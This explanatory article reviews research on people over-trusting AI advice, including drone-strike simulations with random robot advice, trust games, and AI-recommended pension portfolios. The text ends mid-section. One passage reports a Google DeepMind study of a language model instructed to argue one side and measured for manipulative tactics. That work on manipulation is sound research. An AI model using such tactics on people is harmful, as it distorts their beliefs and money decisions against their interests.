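# Over-trust in AI advice in high-stakes decisions: money, military targets and food

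## What over-trust means and how it is measured

Over-trust in AI advice means trusting an AI system's recommendations more than its reliability warrants. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study it mostly through experiments in which a person facing a decision receives a recommendation from a program or a robot and is free to follow or reject it. Some of these experiments concern high-stakes decisions, such as where to put money, whether a military target is an enemy or a civilian, and whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

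Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 people play drone operators. The participants classified each target as enemy or civilian, heard a robot's opinion, and classified the target again. They did not know that the robot's opinion was random. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their answer in 58.3% of cases. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their final answers in cases where the robot disagreed were close to chance, at 53.8%.

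These participants did worse because they listened to the robot. It is harder to say whether they trusted it too much, for two reasons. Trust is an attitude, and Holbrook and colleagues mainly measured behaviour. Also, nobody had told the participants how often the robot was right.

### Trust and reliance

Many researchers take their definitions from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of work on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output, whatever the person thinks of it.

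A graph can show how a person's trust compares with a machine's capability, with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match. Points above the diagonal represent over-trust, and points below it represent distrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* over-trusted their navigation system. They did not step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills showed distrust when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

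A person whose trust matches a system's capability overall can still accept the wrong recommendations and reject the right ones. Lee and See therefore add two more properties. Resolution is how precisely trust tracks differences in capability. When it is poor, a machine can get much better or worse while the person's trust hardly changes. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than the whole system. Someone who thinks a chatbot is good with recipes but bad with fungi has more specific trust than someone who just thinks it is good.

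Other definitions are based on risk. *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) reports that Wagner and colleagues describe over-trust as misunderstanding the risk of an action, where the person underestimates the loss if the robot fails, the chance that it fails, or both. By that definition, someone who knows exactly how often a mushroom app errs can still over-trust it if they underestimate the harm a poisonous mushroom does.

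Over-reliance and under-reliance describe behaviour. A person over-relies by following wrong advice when their own judgment would have been better, and under-relies by rejecting correct advice when their own judgment is worse. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, is one proposed cause of over-reliance.

Questionnaires measure the attitude and choices measure the behaviour, and the two can differ. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and mean to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the things that affect reliance apart from trust, so a clerk with a long queue may accept the output of a program they doubt.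 Self-confidence also matters, because someone who thinks they would do worse alone has reason to follow a mediocre adviser.

A high score on a trust questionnaire does not reliably predict what a person will do with a particular piece of advice. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) measured both reported trust and behaviour in 300 people and found only a weak correlation between them. Lee and See cite an older and more surprising result, in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures in one condition, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

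### First answer, advice, final answer

Psychologists call the usual set-up a judge-advisor system and have long used it to study advice between people. The participant studies the case, gives a first answer, sees the recommendation, and then gives a final answer, keeping or changing the first. In some versions participants also rate their confidence before and after the advice, because advice can change a person's confidence without changing their answer. Holbrook's participants, for instance, became less confident when they kept an answer that the robot had contradicted.

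*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 papers measuring whether people followed AI advice when they should. Twenty used the two-step design and four showed the advice from the start (some did both). Seven used a simulated AI, which lets researchers decide beforehand which recommendations will be wrong.

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the advice. The switch fraction, or reversal rate, covers only decisions in which the person's first answer differed from the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines it as the share of those decisions in which the person switched to the adviser's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved towards the adviser's number as a fraction of the distance between that number and their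 first estimate. Someone who first values a stock at $100, is told $200 and settles on $150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

When people see the advice together with the case, they give no first answer, so researchers can't count switches. Researchers can see that a person agreed with the AI, but they can't tell from that one answer whether the AI influenced it. But this design resembles software that shows its recommendation from the start, and it avoids asking for a first answer, which may itself change how people treat the advice.

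To reduce over-reliance, Buçinca and colleagues proposed making people commit to an answer first, so that they think about the AI's recommendation before they accept it. In their comparison, this reduced over-reliance more than explanations did (an explanation is information shown with an AI's answer to indicate why it gave that answer). Spillner and colleagues found that answering first increased over-reliance in their task. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The simulated AI was wrong about four of the 15, so its accuracy was 73%, close to the 70% that people had reached unaided in a pilot. Until someone explains why the results differ, it is risky to assume that a finding from one study design applies to the other.

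Spillner and colleagues also counted it as over-reliance whenever a participant accepted a wrong recommendation, even if the participant would have made the same mistake alone.

### A hundred decisions

Suppose a person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with the help of an AI that is right 80 times. Alone, the person is right 70 times, and the two make their mistakes independently of each other. The outcome might look like this:

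| | Followed | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Advice wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The person agreed with the AI 88 times, which looks like deference. It was also good for them. They finished with 84 right answers (76 + 8), where alone they would have had 70. And most of the agreement had nothing to do with the advice, as one can see by adding the first answers:

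| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Decisions | Traditional label | Appropriateness label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | right | right | 56 | appropriate reliance | none |
| wrong | right | right | 20 | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 4 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 6 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance |
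| right | wrong | right | 8 | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 6 | over-reliance | none |

In 62 decisions (56 + 6), the person gave the same answer as the AI before seeing the AI's answer. In the other 38, they disagreed, and the person switched to the AI's answer in 26, a reversal rate of 68%. Twenty of the switches corrected a mistake and six introduced one, which explains the net gain of 14.

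The labels come from Raees and Papangelis, who found ten papers using the traditional count and ten using the appropriateness count, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Under the traditional count, the person over-relied in 12 of the 20 cases of wrong advice, or 60%. The appropriateness count includes only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice, so the person over-relied in 6 of 14, or 43%. It excludes the six cases where the person had already made the same mistake as the AI, because the advice changed nothing. This count fits the definition of over-reliance as following wrong advice when one's own judgment would have done better, but researchers can use it only if they collected first answers.

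Suppose the same person instead has an AI that is right half the time, and switches to its answer just as readily. They disagree with it 50 times, and the AI is wrong in 35 of those cases because the person is right more often than it is. If they switch 34 times, they abandon a right answer 24 times and a wrong one ten times. They end with 56 right answers, 14 fewer than with no advice, whereas the same 68% reversal rate gave them 14 extra right answers with the earlier adviser. Neither the agreement rate nor the reversal rate is enough to establish over-reliance without knowledge of how good the advice was and how well the person would have done alone.

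When an experiment shows people the advice from the start, a control group that gets no advice is the main way to find out how they would have decided alone. In two-step experiments, people's first answers provide most of this information. But some people change their minds on a second look even without advice, and researchers need a group that answers twice without advice to find out how many.

A control group is also useful when nobody can know the right answer in advance. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner, 2023) describes a game in which a player decides whether to hand money to a partner, who may return part of it or keep everything. Nothing reliably predicts what the partner will do. Schreck and colleagues therefore look at what a control group does when it sees the same history of the partner's choices but receives no advice, and they also ask players for their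 own intuition. They interpret following the AI against both as a sign of over-trust, however the round turns out. This is a looser standard than a wrong answer in the table above, and it requires a further argument that the intuition was good.

These measures are hard to apply to conversations with a large language model (LLM), a system such as ChatGPT that produces text and can give advice. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that such advice often doesn't arrive at a single moment, and that a reply may be partly right or argue for both options. If a user accepts the LLM's argument but rejects its recommendation, it is unclear whether they relied on it. The drone and money experiments avoid this difficulty because the advice in them is a single recommendation between two options.

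There are four views of what such experiments have found, even when the definitions are settled. The first is that people are prone to over-trust AI. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people have a strong propensity to over-trust unreliable AI when they are uncertain, and *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports that merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to follow it against the available information and their own assessment. The second view, held by Buçinca and colleagues, is that better procedures can reduce over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis partly support this, since they list making people think first and offering a second opinion among the measures that helped, but found no effect from several kinds of explanation. Third, others may object that following the advice was reasonable given what participants knew. Irlenbusch (2026),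 in *Human Trust in AI*, does not make that argument about the drone experiments, but his definition leaves room for it. He speaks of over-reliance when people follow AI despite evidence that it is deficient, and Holbrook's participants received no feedback on the robot's accuracy. The fourth view is that people give AI no special deference, or even under-use it. Its best-known support is Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's work on algorithm aversion, which means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than the same advice from a person. Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, and Irlenbusch takes the two findings together to mean that people neither uniformly distrust algorithms nor uniformly defer to them.

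## Drone-strike simulations: people followed random advice about whether to kill

The drone experiments of Holbrook and colleagues are the strongest evidence that people are prone to over-trust AI. The robot had told participants that it made mistakes, and they had just seen photographs of the kind of people a wrong answer would kill. When the robot's random answers contradicted theirs, they still switched to its answer more often than not.

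### One trial

In the first experiment the participant sat facing a wall, about two metres from a life-size humanoid robot or a projection of one. Eight greyscale aerial photographs of buildings flashed up on the wall for 650 milliseconds each with no pause between them, so the whole series took 5.2 seconds. Four had a tick over them, meaning that enemies were there, and four had a tilde (~), meaning civilian allies. One of the photographs then came back without its symbol and stayed up for as long as the participant needed. The task was to remember which symbol it had carried. The rest of the trial went like this:

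1. The participant answered "enemy" or "ally" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
2. The robot gave its own opinion.
3. The participant answered again, with the same answer or the other one, and rated their confidence again.
4. The robot commented on the second answer. If the participant had held out against it, it repeated its disagreement. If they had come round, it might say "Thank you for changing your mind".
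5. The participant fired a missile or withdrew.

The robot turned towards the wall as if it were watching, but it could not process images. Over 12 trials, it agreed with the participant's first answer six times and disagreed six times, in an order the researchers had fixed beforehand, so it was right about half the time overall. When it disagreed, it was wrong about 72% of the time, because there were only two possible answers and participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time.

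Participants knew none of this. The robot had told them that it was programmed for this sort of image but could make mistakes, and that the decisions were theirs. It also said that its software was separate from the software showing the photographs, so it had no access to the answers. It agreed with them in the single practice trial. After that, nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right. Holbrook and colleagues left out feedback on purpose, because people who make grave decisions, such as whom to treat first in an emergency, often can't find out in time whether they chose well.

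The researchers also tried to make the stakes feel real. A slideshow showed civilians, including children, then a drone firing a missile and the devastation after a strike. Participants were told that some sites held violent extremists and that sparing them would also get civilians killed, so never firing would not keep civilians safe. Nobody was in danger and no money depended on the answers, but participants reported taking the task seriously, and the second experiment excluded anyone who said they had not.

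### What the participants did

The first experiment used 135 students, who took part for course credit. The second used 423 adults in the United States, who were on average twice as old and did the same task online for $4.50.

| | Experiment 1 (students) | Experiment 2 (online) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answers right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
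| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Final decision to fire or withdraw went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The last row shows how often people reversed the decision to kill, meaning that they first answered "enemy" and then withdrew, or first answered "ally" and then fired the missile. These rates are close to the rates for identification, so people did not just agree with the robot about what they had seen to humour it and then act on their own first answer. They had heard from the robot twice by then, so the missile decision is not an independent test of its influence.

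Participants were more likely to change their answer if they had first chosen "enemy" than if they had first chosen "ally". In both experiments, the odds of changing (switches divided by non-switches) were about 1.6 times as high after "enemy", calculated from the regression coefficients that Holbrook and colleagues report. The gap was wider for the decision whether to fire the missile, where the odds of going against the first answer were 2.1 times as high after "enemy" in Experiment 1 and 2.3 times as high in Experiment 2. The researchers think that people were reluctant to kill even in a simulation, and suggest that bad advice to hold fire may be more persuasive than bad advice to attack. This gives some protection against attacking an ally by mistake, but in the scenario, sparing an enemy also led to civilian deaths.

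The robot also affected people's confidence, which averaged about 55 on the 100-point scale for first answers. When the robot agreed and people kept their answer, their confidence rose by 16 points in both experiments. The accuracy figures don't capture this increase, which was unjustified because the robot agreed at random. When the robot disagreed and people kept their answer, their confidence fell by 9.5 points in Experiment 1 and 8.4 in Experiment 2.

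People were initially more confident in the answers they kept when the robot disagreed than in those they changed. In Experiment 1, the averages were 66 and 49. The students were no more confident after switching, with an average of 48, while the online participants gained about four points. So people typically switched from one doubtful answer to another, and few seem to have been convinced that the robot had caught a mistake.

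### What following the robot cost

To work out the cost, one needs to know how many of the switches were mistakes. Holbrook and colleagues report that people were more likely to switch when their first answer was wrong, but their paper does not give separate rates for right and wrong first answers. Simple algebra on the published figures gives an estimate. Suppose that first answers were as accurate in the disagreement trials as in the experiment as a whole, and let *c* be the share of right first answers that people reversed and *w* the share of wrong ones. Then in Experiment 1:

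- all reversals: 0.721*c* + 0.279*w* = 0.583
- right final answers: 0.721(1 − *c*) + 0.279*w* = 0.538

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.721(2*c* − 1) = 0.045, so *c* is about 53% and *w* about 72%. Out of 100 disagreements, people were right at first in 72 and wrong in 28. They then abandoned 38 of their right answers and corrected 20 of their mistakes, so they finished with 54 right answers.

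So the students had some ability to tell when a contradiction was right. If they had switched 58.3% of the time regardless of whether their first answer was correct, they would have finished at 46%. The estimated switching rates of 53% and 72% give a ratio of 2.2, which fits the paper's regression, where the odds of switching were about 2.3 times as high after a wrong first answer.

For Experiment 2, the same algebra gives a result that conflicts with the regression. It implies that people reversed about 70% of their right answers and 62% of their wrong ones, but in the regression the odds of switching were about 2.1 times as high after a wrong answer. If people had switched equally often whether they were right or wrong, 45% of their final answers would have been right. If they switched more often when they were wrong, as in the regression, the figure should be above 45%, but the published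 figure is 41.3%.

The published figures for Experiment 2 therefore conflict if first answers were equally accurate in agreement and disagreement trials. Unequal accuracy could explain the conflict, but only if first answers were right more than 75% of the time when the robot was about to disagree and less than 55% of the time when it was about to agree. Such a large gap is hard to believe, because the researchers had fixed the robot's pattern in advance and the photographs came in random order. Perhaps one of the numbers is a mistake, or the researchers calculated it on a different set of trials. The data are public, so someone could check.

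If the regression and the reversal rate are right, final accuracy in the disagreement trials of Experiment 2 was probably around 50%, a loss of about 13 to 15 points instead of the published 23.7. This discrepancy doesn't affect the reversal rate, but Experiment 1 is the safer source for how much accuracy people lost by following the robot.

The 18.3-point drop in Experiment 1 also applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, people almost always kept their first answer, so their accuracy must have stayed near 72%. Averaging the two halves gives about 63% over all 12 trials, a fall of nine points. A typical student would have identified 8.7 of the 12 targets correctly alone and 7.6 after hearing the robot, so the advice caused about one extra error per person. For Experiment 2, the published figures give a fall from 65% to about 53%, or 1.4 targets, but this estimate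 depends on the 41.3% figure, which is open to the same doubt.

Press accounts made the results look simpler and somewhat worse. UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a press release from the university where Holbrook works, reports that accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50% after the robot's advice, but doesn't mention that this happened only when the robot disagreed. It also says at the start that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds, though it later correctly says that people changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. The trade magazine The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI for life and death* also reports that two-thirds of subjects let the AI influence them.

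The 67% reversal rate is the share of disagreements with the robot in which participants changed their minds. Each participant faced six disagreements, so the same rate could arise if two-thirds of people always gave in and the rest never did, or if everyone gave in four times out of six. The figure comes from the online experiment, and the rate among the students was lower.

### The robot's body, voice and apparent competence

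The students' deference does not seem to have depended on having an impressive machine in the room. In Experiment 1, 66 students worked with a physical RoboThespian, a robot 1.75 metres tall with an expressive face and moving arms and fingers, and 69 worked with a life-size projection of it. Holbrook and colleagues expected the physical robot to have more influence, partly because Bainbridge and colleagues had found that people were more willing to follow a robot's odd suggestions, such as throwing books in the bin, when it was physically there. Holbrook's team found no such difference, either for identifications or for decisions to kill. Almost the only difference was that students rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent (4.09 against 3.86 on a five-point scale).

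Both versions looked and behaved very much like a person, which might have drowned out any effect of being in the room. Experiment 2 therefore compared three on-screen robots:

| Robot | Participants | Changed their answer when it disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid that talked and reacted to their choices | 146 | 67.9% |
| Box-like machine with cameras that talked and reacted in the same way | 139 | 68.9% |
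| The same machine, giving only its verdict in a text box | 138 | 65.1% |

Talking and reacting added three or four percentage points, and a human shape added nothing further. For decisions to kill, the talking humanoid's effect was borderline statistically significant, and the talking machine's was not significant.

The text-box result is the best evidence that the finding is general. People still switched in 65% of disagreements when the machine had no face, didn't comment on their choices and didn't thank them for changing their minds. Politeness towards a robot that kept arguing can therefore explain only a small part of the effect. The machine did explain the task aloud at the start, which may have left an impression that lasted into the trials, but its output during the trials was close to what ordinary software would show.

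People who rated the robot as more intelligent switched more. The average rating was about 4 out of 5 for every version of the robot. In Experiment 2, participants also rated how good they and the robot were at the task, from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect). They gave the robot 3.78 and themselves 2.85 on average, but they were right more often than the robot, 65% of the time compared with 50%. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people switched because they trusted the robot's ability, and not only because they wanted to conform.

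These ratings are evidence about trust itself, not only behaviour, and they were higher than the robot's random advice justified. But people filled in the questionnaires after the last trial. Someone who had just given in to a robot four times had a motive to decide that it was clever, so the link between switching and higher ratings may partly exist because switching raised the ratings.

No group in the experiments answered twice without advice, so it is unclear how many of the switches would have happened anyway. Only 1% to 2% of people switched after the robot agreed with them. This suggests the number is small, although the agreement may have made people stick with their first answer. The experiments also had no human adviser. They can show that people gave way to a machine whose advice was random, but a confident stranger might have had the same effect.

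### How far the result reaches

Holbrook and colleagues say they designed their task to make people uncertain about something grave, not to model how armed forces identify targets. An analyst looking at a real target would not have to recall which of two symbols had appeared on a photograph for two-thirds of a second. None of the participants took part as military personnel, and the researchers recommend repeating the work with soldiers, police and emergency medics. They also describe the task as hard but not particularly stressful. They suspect stress would make people trust a machine more, but they did not test this.

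In UC Merced's press release, Holbrook extends the finding to police officers deciding whether to shoot, paramedics deciding whom to treat first and, to some degree, people buying a house. These decisions share the uncertainty of the drone task, but a house buyer can commission a survey and wait a week, while the drone participants had no way to check anything.

Holbrook and colleagues accept that switching to the AI's answer helps people in narrow tasks where AI clearly beats them. They doubt that AI will be as reliable where a decision depends on understanding a whole situation, and they note that developers may have no reliable way to check a targeting system's answers. If officials count everyone killed in a strike as a combatant unless someone proves otherwise, the records will make a bad system look accurate. The researchers would rather change the procedure, for example by having people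 deliberate before they see the recommendation, or by showing it only when they ask for it. Participants in the drone task already committed to an answer before they heard the robot, but this was not enough to protect them from its random advice.

Holbrook's laboratory has since moved to virtual reality, which addresses the lack of stress. UC Merced's *How I AI*, an undated profile of the laboratory, describes simulated shootings and simulated fires with heat and the smell of burning. In one study, more than half of the participants delayed their escape because a robot told them to stay. Robots have also led people past clearly marked exits, which would mean that people over-trust advice even when they can see evidence against it. The profile reports that people were significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones, whereas the drone experiment found hardly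 any difference. The profile is weaker evidence than the drone paper because it gives no sample sizes or comparison rate for people without a robot.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, found much less deference in a related task. They analysed answers from US Army cadets and from 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were all aged 25 or under and had some university education. Each person had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, the estimated chance that a member of the public would switch to it was 18.2%, and the chance was lower for cadets.

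The 18.2% in the aircraft task is a share of all cases of wrong advice, not a reversal rate, but the drone results can be expressed the same way. In Experiment 1, 72% of the robot's wrong opinions contradicted a correct first answer, and students gave up about 53% of those answers. They therefore switched to a wrong answer in about 38% of all cases of wrong advice, which is still about twice the rate in the aircraft task.

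One likely reason is that people could check the advice. The 18.2% comes from the easier rounds, in which the aircraft's features were visible enough to compare with a guide. Participants had also done five practice rounds with feedback, so they had some idea of their own ability. The drone participants had neither a way to check nor this practice. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove that checking made the difference, but that explanation fits the drone experiments, where the people who were least sure of what they had seen gave in most.

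Kahn and colleagues also report that the public rejected right advice in 45.1% of trials and followed wrong advice in 9.0%. This would be strong evidence against a general tendency to over-trust if the first figure counted only rejections, but it seems to include people who already agreed with the AI and kept their answer. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so 45.1% of all trials is about 90% of the trials with right advice. People cannot have started out wrong that often, because they got about half of the practice rounds right.

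Some military studies report scepticism of AI advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they were averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. The Australian Army Research Centre concluded from its own simulations of lethal force that researchers should not assume people will always take an AI tool's data into account.

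Whether people trust advice may depend as much on the kind of question as on who is answering it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants who had a robot adviser often questioned whether a machine could understand right and wrong, and none described following it blindly. One thought the robot was useful for intelligence but not for advice. The robot in the drone simulations only claimed to remember which symbol had been on a photograph, and never offered a moral opinion. People may find it much easier to believe that a machine has a better memory than they do.

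## Risky money decisions: following AI advice at a cost to oneself and others

In the drone experiments, no money depended on the answers, and wrong answers hurt nobody. In experiments on money decisions, researchers can pay participants according to their choices, so following bad advice costs them real money, though usually not much. Researchers can also let one participant's choice change what another earns. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck did both in *Trust and reliance on AI*, and reported that people who over-relied on AI advice often did worse themselves and harmed others.

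### The investment game

Schreck and colleagues described their game at a conference in 2023, while the research was still under way, so the final design may differ from their description. They adapted it from the trust game that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995. A round goes like this:

1. One player, the investor, has a sum of money and either keeps all of it or sends all of it to another player, the partner.
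2. If the investor sends the money, the researchers triple it.
3. The partner either keeps the whole amount or returns half of it.

Participants play several rounds, each with a new, randomly chosen partner, so investors can't build up goodwill with a partner or punish one who kept the money. An investor's best guide to what a partner will do is the record of that partner's past decisions. In one round, which the researchers choose in advance, investors also receive a recommendation based on this record. Some read that it came from an expert, and others that it came from an AI, a generative pre-trained transformer (the type of model behind ChatGPT). A control group gets no advice.

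Other trust games let the investor decide how much to risk. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes one in which people could send any part of 100 points to an AI, which received three times that amount and could return any amount of it. The number of points sent measured trust. An all-or-nothing choice doesn't measure how much an investor trusts the AI, but it shows clearly whether the investor followed the advice. In the 100-point game, people risked their points on how the AI itself would behave, whereas in Schreck's game the AI only gives advice and another person decides what happens to the money.

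### What a wrong recommendation costs each player

Suppose the investor starts with $10 and the partner with nothing.

| Investor | Partner | Investor ends with | Partner ends with | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the money | makes no decision | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Sends it | returns half | $15 | $15 | $30 |
| Sends it | keeps everything | $0 | $30 | $30 |

An investor who sends $10 gets back $15 if the partner returns half. If the chance of this is *p*, sending the money returns $15 × *p* on average, so it beats keeping the $10 only if *p* is greater than two-thirds.

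That threshold applies to a risk-neutral investor, who cares only about the average payoff. An investor who dislikes risk needs better odds. Economists often represent such an investor by assuming that the value of money grows with its square root, which raises the threshold to 82%. An investor who cares about the partner can accept worse odds, because the partner gains whenever the investor sends the money. If the investor values a dollar for the partner as much as ten cents for themselves, they should send the money when the chance of a return is above 52%. If they value the partner's dollar at 34 cents or more, they should always send it.

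The investor can make two kinds of mistake. An investor who refuses a partner who would have returned the money gives up $5, and the partner loses $15. An investor who sends money to a partner who keeps it loses $10, and the partner gains $30. Bad advice can therefore cost the partner money only if it tells the investor to keep the $10.

Wrong advice to keep the money is also harder to detect, because an investor who sends nothing usually doesn't learn what the partner would have done. Schreck and colleagues designed the game without a particular setting so that the results might apply to decisions such as hiring and lending. An employer who wrongly rejects an applicant on an AI's advice may lose only a little and never discover the mistake, but the applicant misses out on a job.

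Advice can contradict an investor's intuition and still be right. Suppose a partner has returned the money in two rounds out of three. Many people would probably send their $10, but two-thirds is only the break-even point, and three rounds are not much evidence. If every rate of return seemed equally likely beforehand, the standard estimate adds one return and one refusal to the record, which gives 3/5. That is below break-even, so an AI would be right to advise a risk-neutral investor to keep the money.

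If the partner has returned money three times out of three, the same method gives a 4/5 chance that they will do so again. Sending $10 is then worth $12 on average, so an investor who follows advice to keep it loses $2 on average. The partner loses $18 on average, from a 4/5 chance of keeping $15 and a 1/5 chance of keeping $30. When the odds only slightly favour sending, an investor who follows bad advice bears very little of the total loss.

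### What people did with the advice

Investors received advice only once, so they had no experience to suggest it was better than their own judgment. Schreck and colleagues therefore argued that people should reject the advice at least where it was most counterintuitive. But *Trust and reliance on AI* reports that knowing the advice came from an AI was enough to make people follow it against the available information and their own view. This often led to inefficient outcomes for the person advised and undesired effects on third parties.

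If the final game kept the 2023 payoffs, the third party is most likely the partner, who would have lost money when investors followed advice to refuse them. The published abstract reports the direction of the effect but not its size, so we can't compare it with the 58% reversal rate among students in the drone experiment.

In one respect this is stronger evidence of over-trust than the drone result. Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory of a photograph to weigh against the robot's advice, whereas the investors had a relevant record and were asked for their own view. A lack of other information is therefore a weaker explanation for the investors' behaviour. But their own view was not necessarily the better guide, as the partner who returned the money two times out of three shows. A strong case of over-reliance needs advice that contradicts a one-sided record, such as a recommendation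 to refuse a partner who has always returned the money.

To test the claim that knowing the advice came from an AI was enough, researchers also have to compare investors told that it came from an AI with investors told that the same advice came from an expert. Comparing advised investors with the control group shows whether advice changed decisions, but advice from any source might have changed them. The 2023 design allows both comparisons.

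People may also follow advice that hurts others because it gives them an excuse. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), evaluators could pay to punish real decision-makers who had acted selfishly or generously after getting advice from an AI, advice from a person, or no advice. They punished selfish people less if the advice had encouraged selfishness, and more if it had encouraged generosity. They held selfish people more responsible after AI advice than after human advice, but did not punish them more. A person who expects this leniency has a reason to follow selfish advice even if they don't trust it. An investor who already wants to keep the $10 might welcome a recommendation to do so, but this can't explain why people followed advice against their own assessment.

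### Following advice and being harmed by it

Advice harms someone only if it changes what they do and the change makes them worse off. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction in a set of Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, a large language model instructed to argue for one side. The researchers then measured changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour, including whether they would commit money.

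They treat these changes only as a stand-in for harmful outcomes, partly because doing participants real harm would be unethical. They also found that the number of manipulative tactics the model used did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. People may be unaffected by manipulative advice, or persuaded by honest advice to do something that suits them badly.

Following AI advice can also help. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's recommendations, and most ended up saving and investing more in line with standard economic theory.

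Losing money also does not prove that the advice was bad. An investor who sends $10 to a partner with a 90% chance of returning half makes a good decision but still loses the $10 one time in ten. In the investment game, researchers can judge the decision by the partner's record instead of the result. The odds of a real investment are much harder to determine.

### Two AI recommendations for the same pension

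In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how far advice changes an investment without assuming that any choice is correct. Their participants were 400 employees in South Korea, aged 35 to 55, whose workplace pension plans leave them to choose the investments and bear the risk. They divided an imaginary pension balance among 11 products, from one that guaranteed their capital to others with a very high risk of loss. They could see each product's past returns, how much those returns varied, and its risk grade.

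Participants then saw an AI's recommended portfolio next to their own and could revise their choice. A computer simulated what the final portfolio would be worth when they turned 60, and they received a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won depending on the result. The pension was imaginary, but a riskier portfolio made the bonus less predictable.

The recommendations came from two OpenAI models current in spring 2024, when the experiment took place. Choi and colleagues gave both models the same instructions and product table, asked each 100 times, and used each model's most frequent answer. GPT-4 Turbo put 60% of the balance into the five highest-risk products, including 30% in a single one. GPT-4o put 20% into those five and spread the balance over ten products. Each participant saw one of the two portfolios at random and knew that it came from an AI, but not which model. Half also read a short explanation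 of the portfolio.

The researchers could then ask how much of the difference between the recommendations appeared in people's final choices. They placed each portfolio on a scale where the conservative recommendation is 0 and the aggressive one is 1. If *A*, *C* and *P* are the lists of percentages in the aggressive, conservative and participant's portfolios, the position is

(*A* − *C*) · (*P* − *C*) / |*A* − *C*|²

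The dot means multiplying the two differences for each product and adding up the results. The denominator is the sum of the squared differences between the recommendations, here 1,350. For example, moving 10% of the balance from the guaranteed product to the one GPT-4 Turbo recommended most heavily shifts a portfolio by 350/1,350, or 0.26, towards the aggressive end.

After adjusting for where people started, Choi and colleagues found that the two groups finished 0.368 apart on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.303 to 0.433. In other words, about 37% of the difference in advice passed into the final portfolios. It changed how much risk people took:

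| | Aggressive recommendation minus conservative one | Resulting difference in final portfolios | Share passed on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected annual return | 3.12 points | 1.22 points | 39% |
| Volatility (standard deviation of returns) | 6.26 points | 2.15 points | 34% |
| Share in high-risk products | 40 points | 13.7 points | 34% |
| Number of products held | −3 | −0.84 | 28% |
| Sharpe ratio | −0.07 | 0.01 | none detected |

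The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's return above that of a safe investment, divided by its volatility, so it measures how much extra return an investor gets for the risk taken. The advice produced no detectable difference in this ratio between the groups. Participants who saw the aggressive portfolio took more risk and could expect a higher return, but their extra return per unit of risk was about the same.

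The gap of 1.22 points a year between the two groups comes only from which of two AI models advised them. Participants' first portfolios had an expected return of about 4.5%. If the aggressive group's savings compound at slightly more than that and the other group's at slightly less, a 45-year-old in the aggressive group with 15 years until retirement would have a pension about a fifth larger on average, with a wider range of possible results.

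#### How far individuals moved

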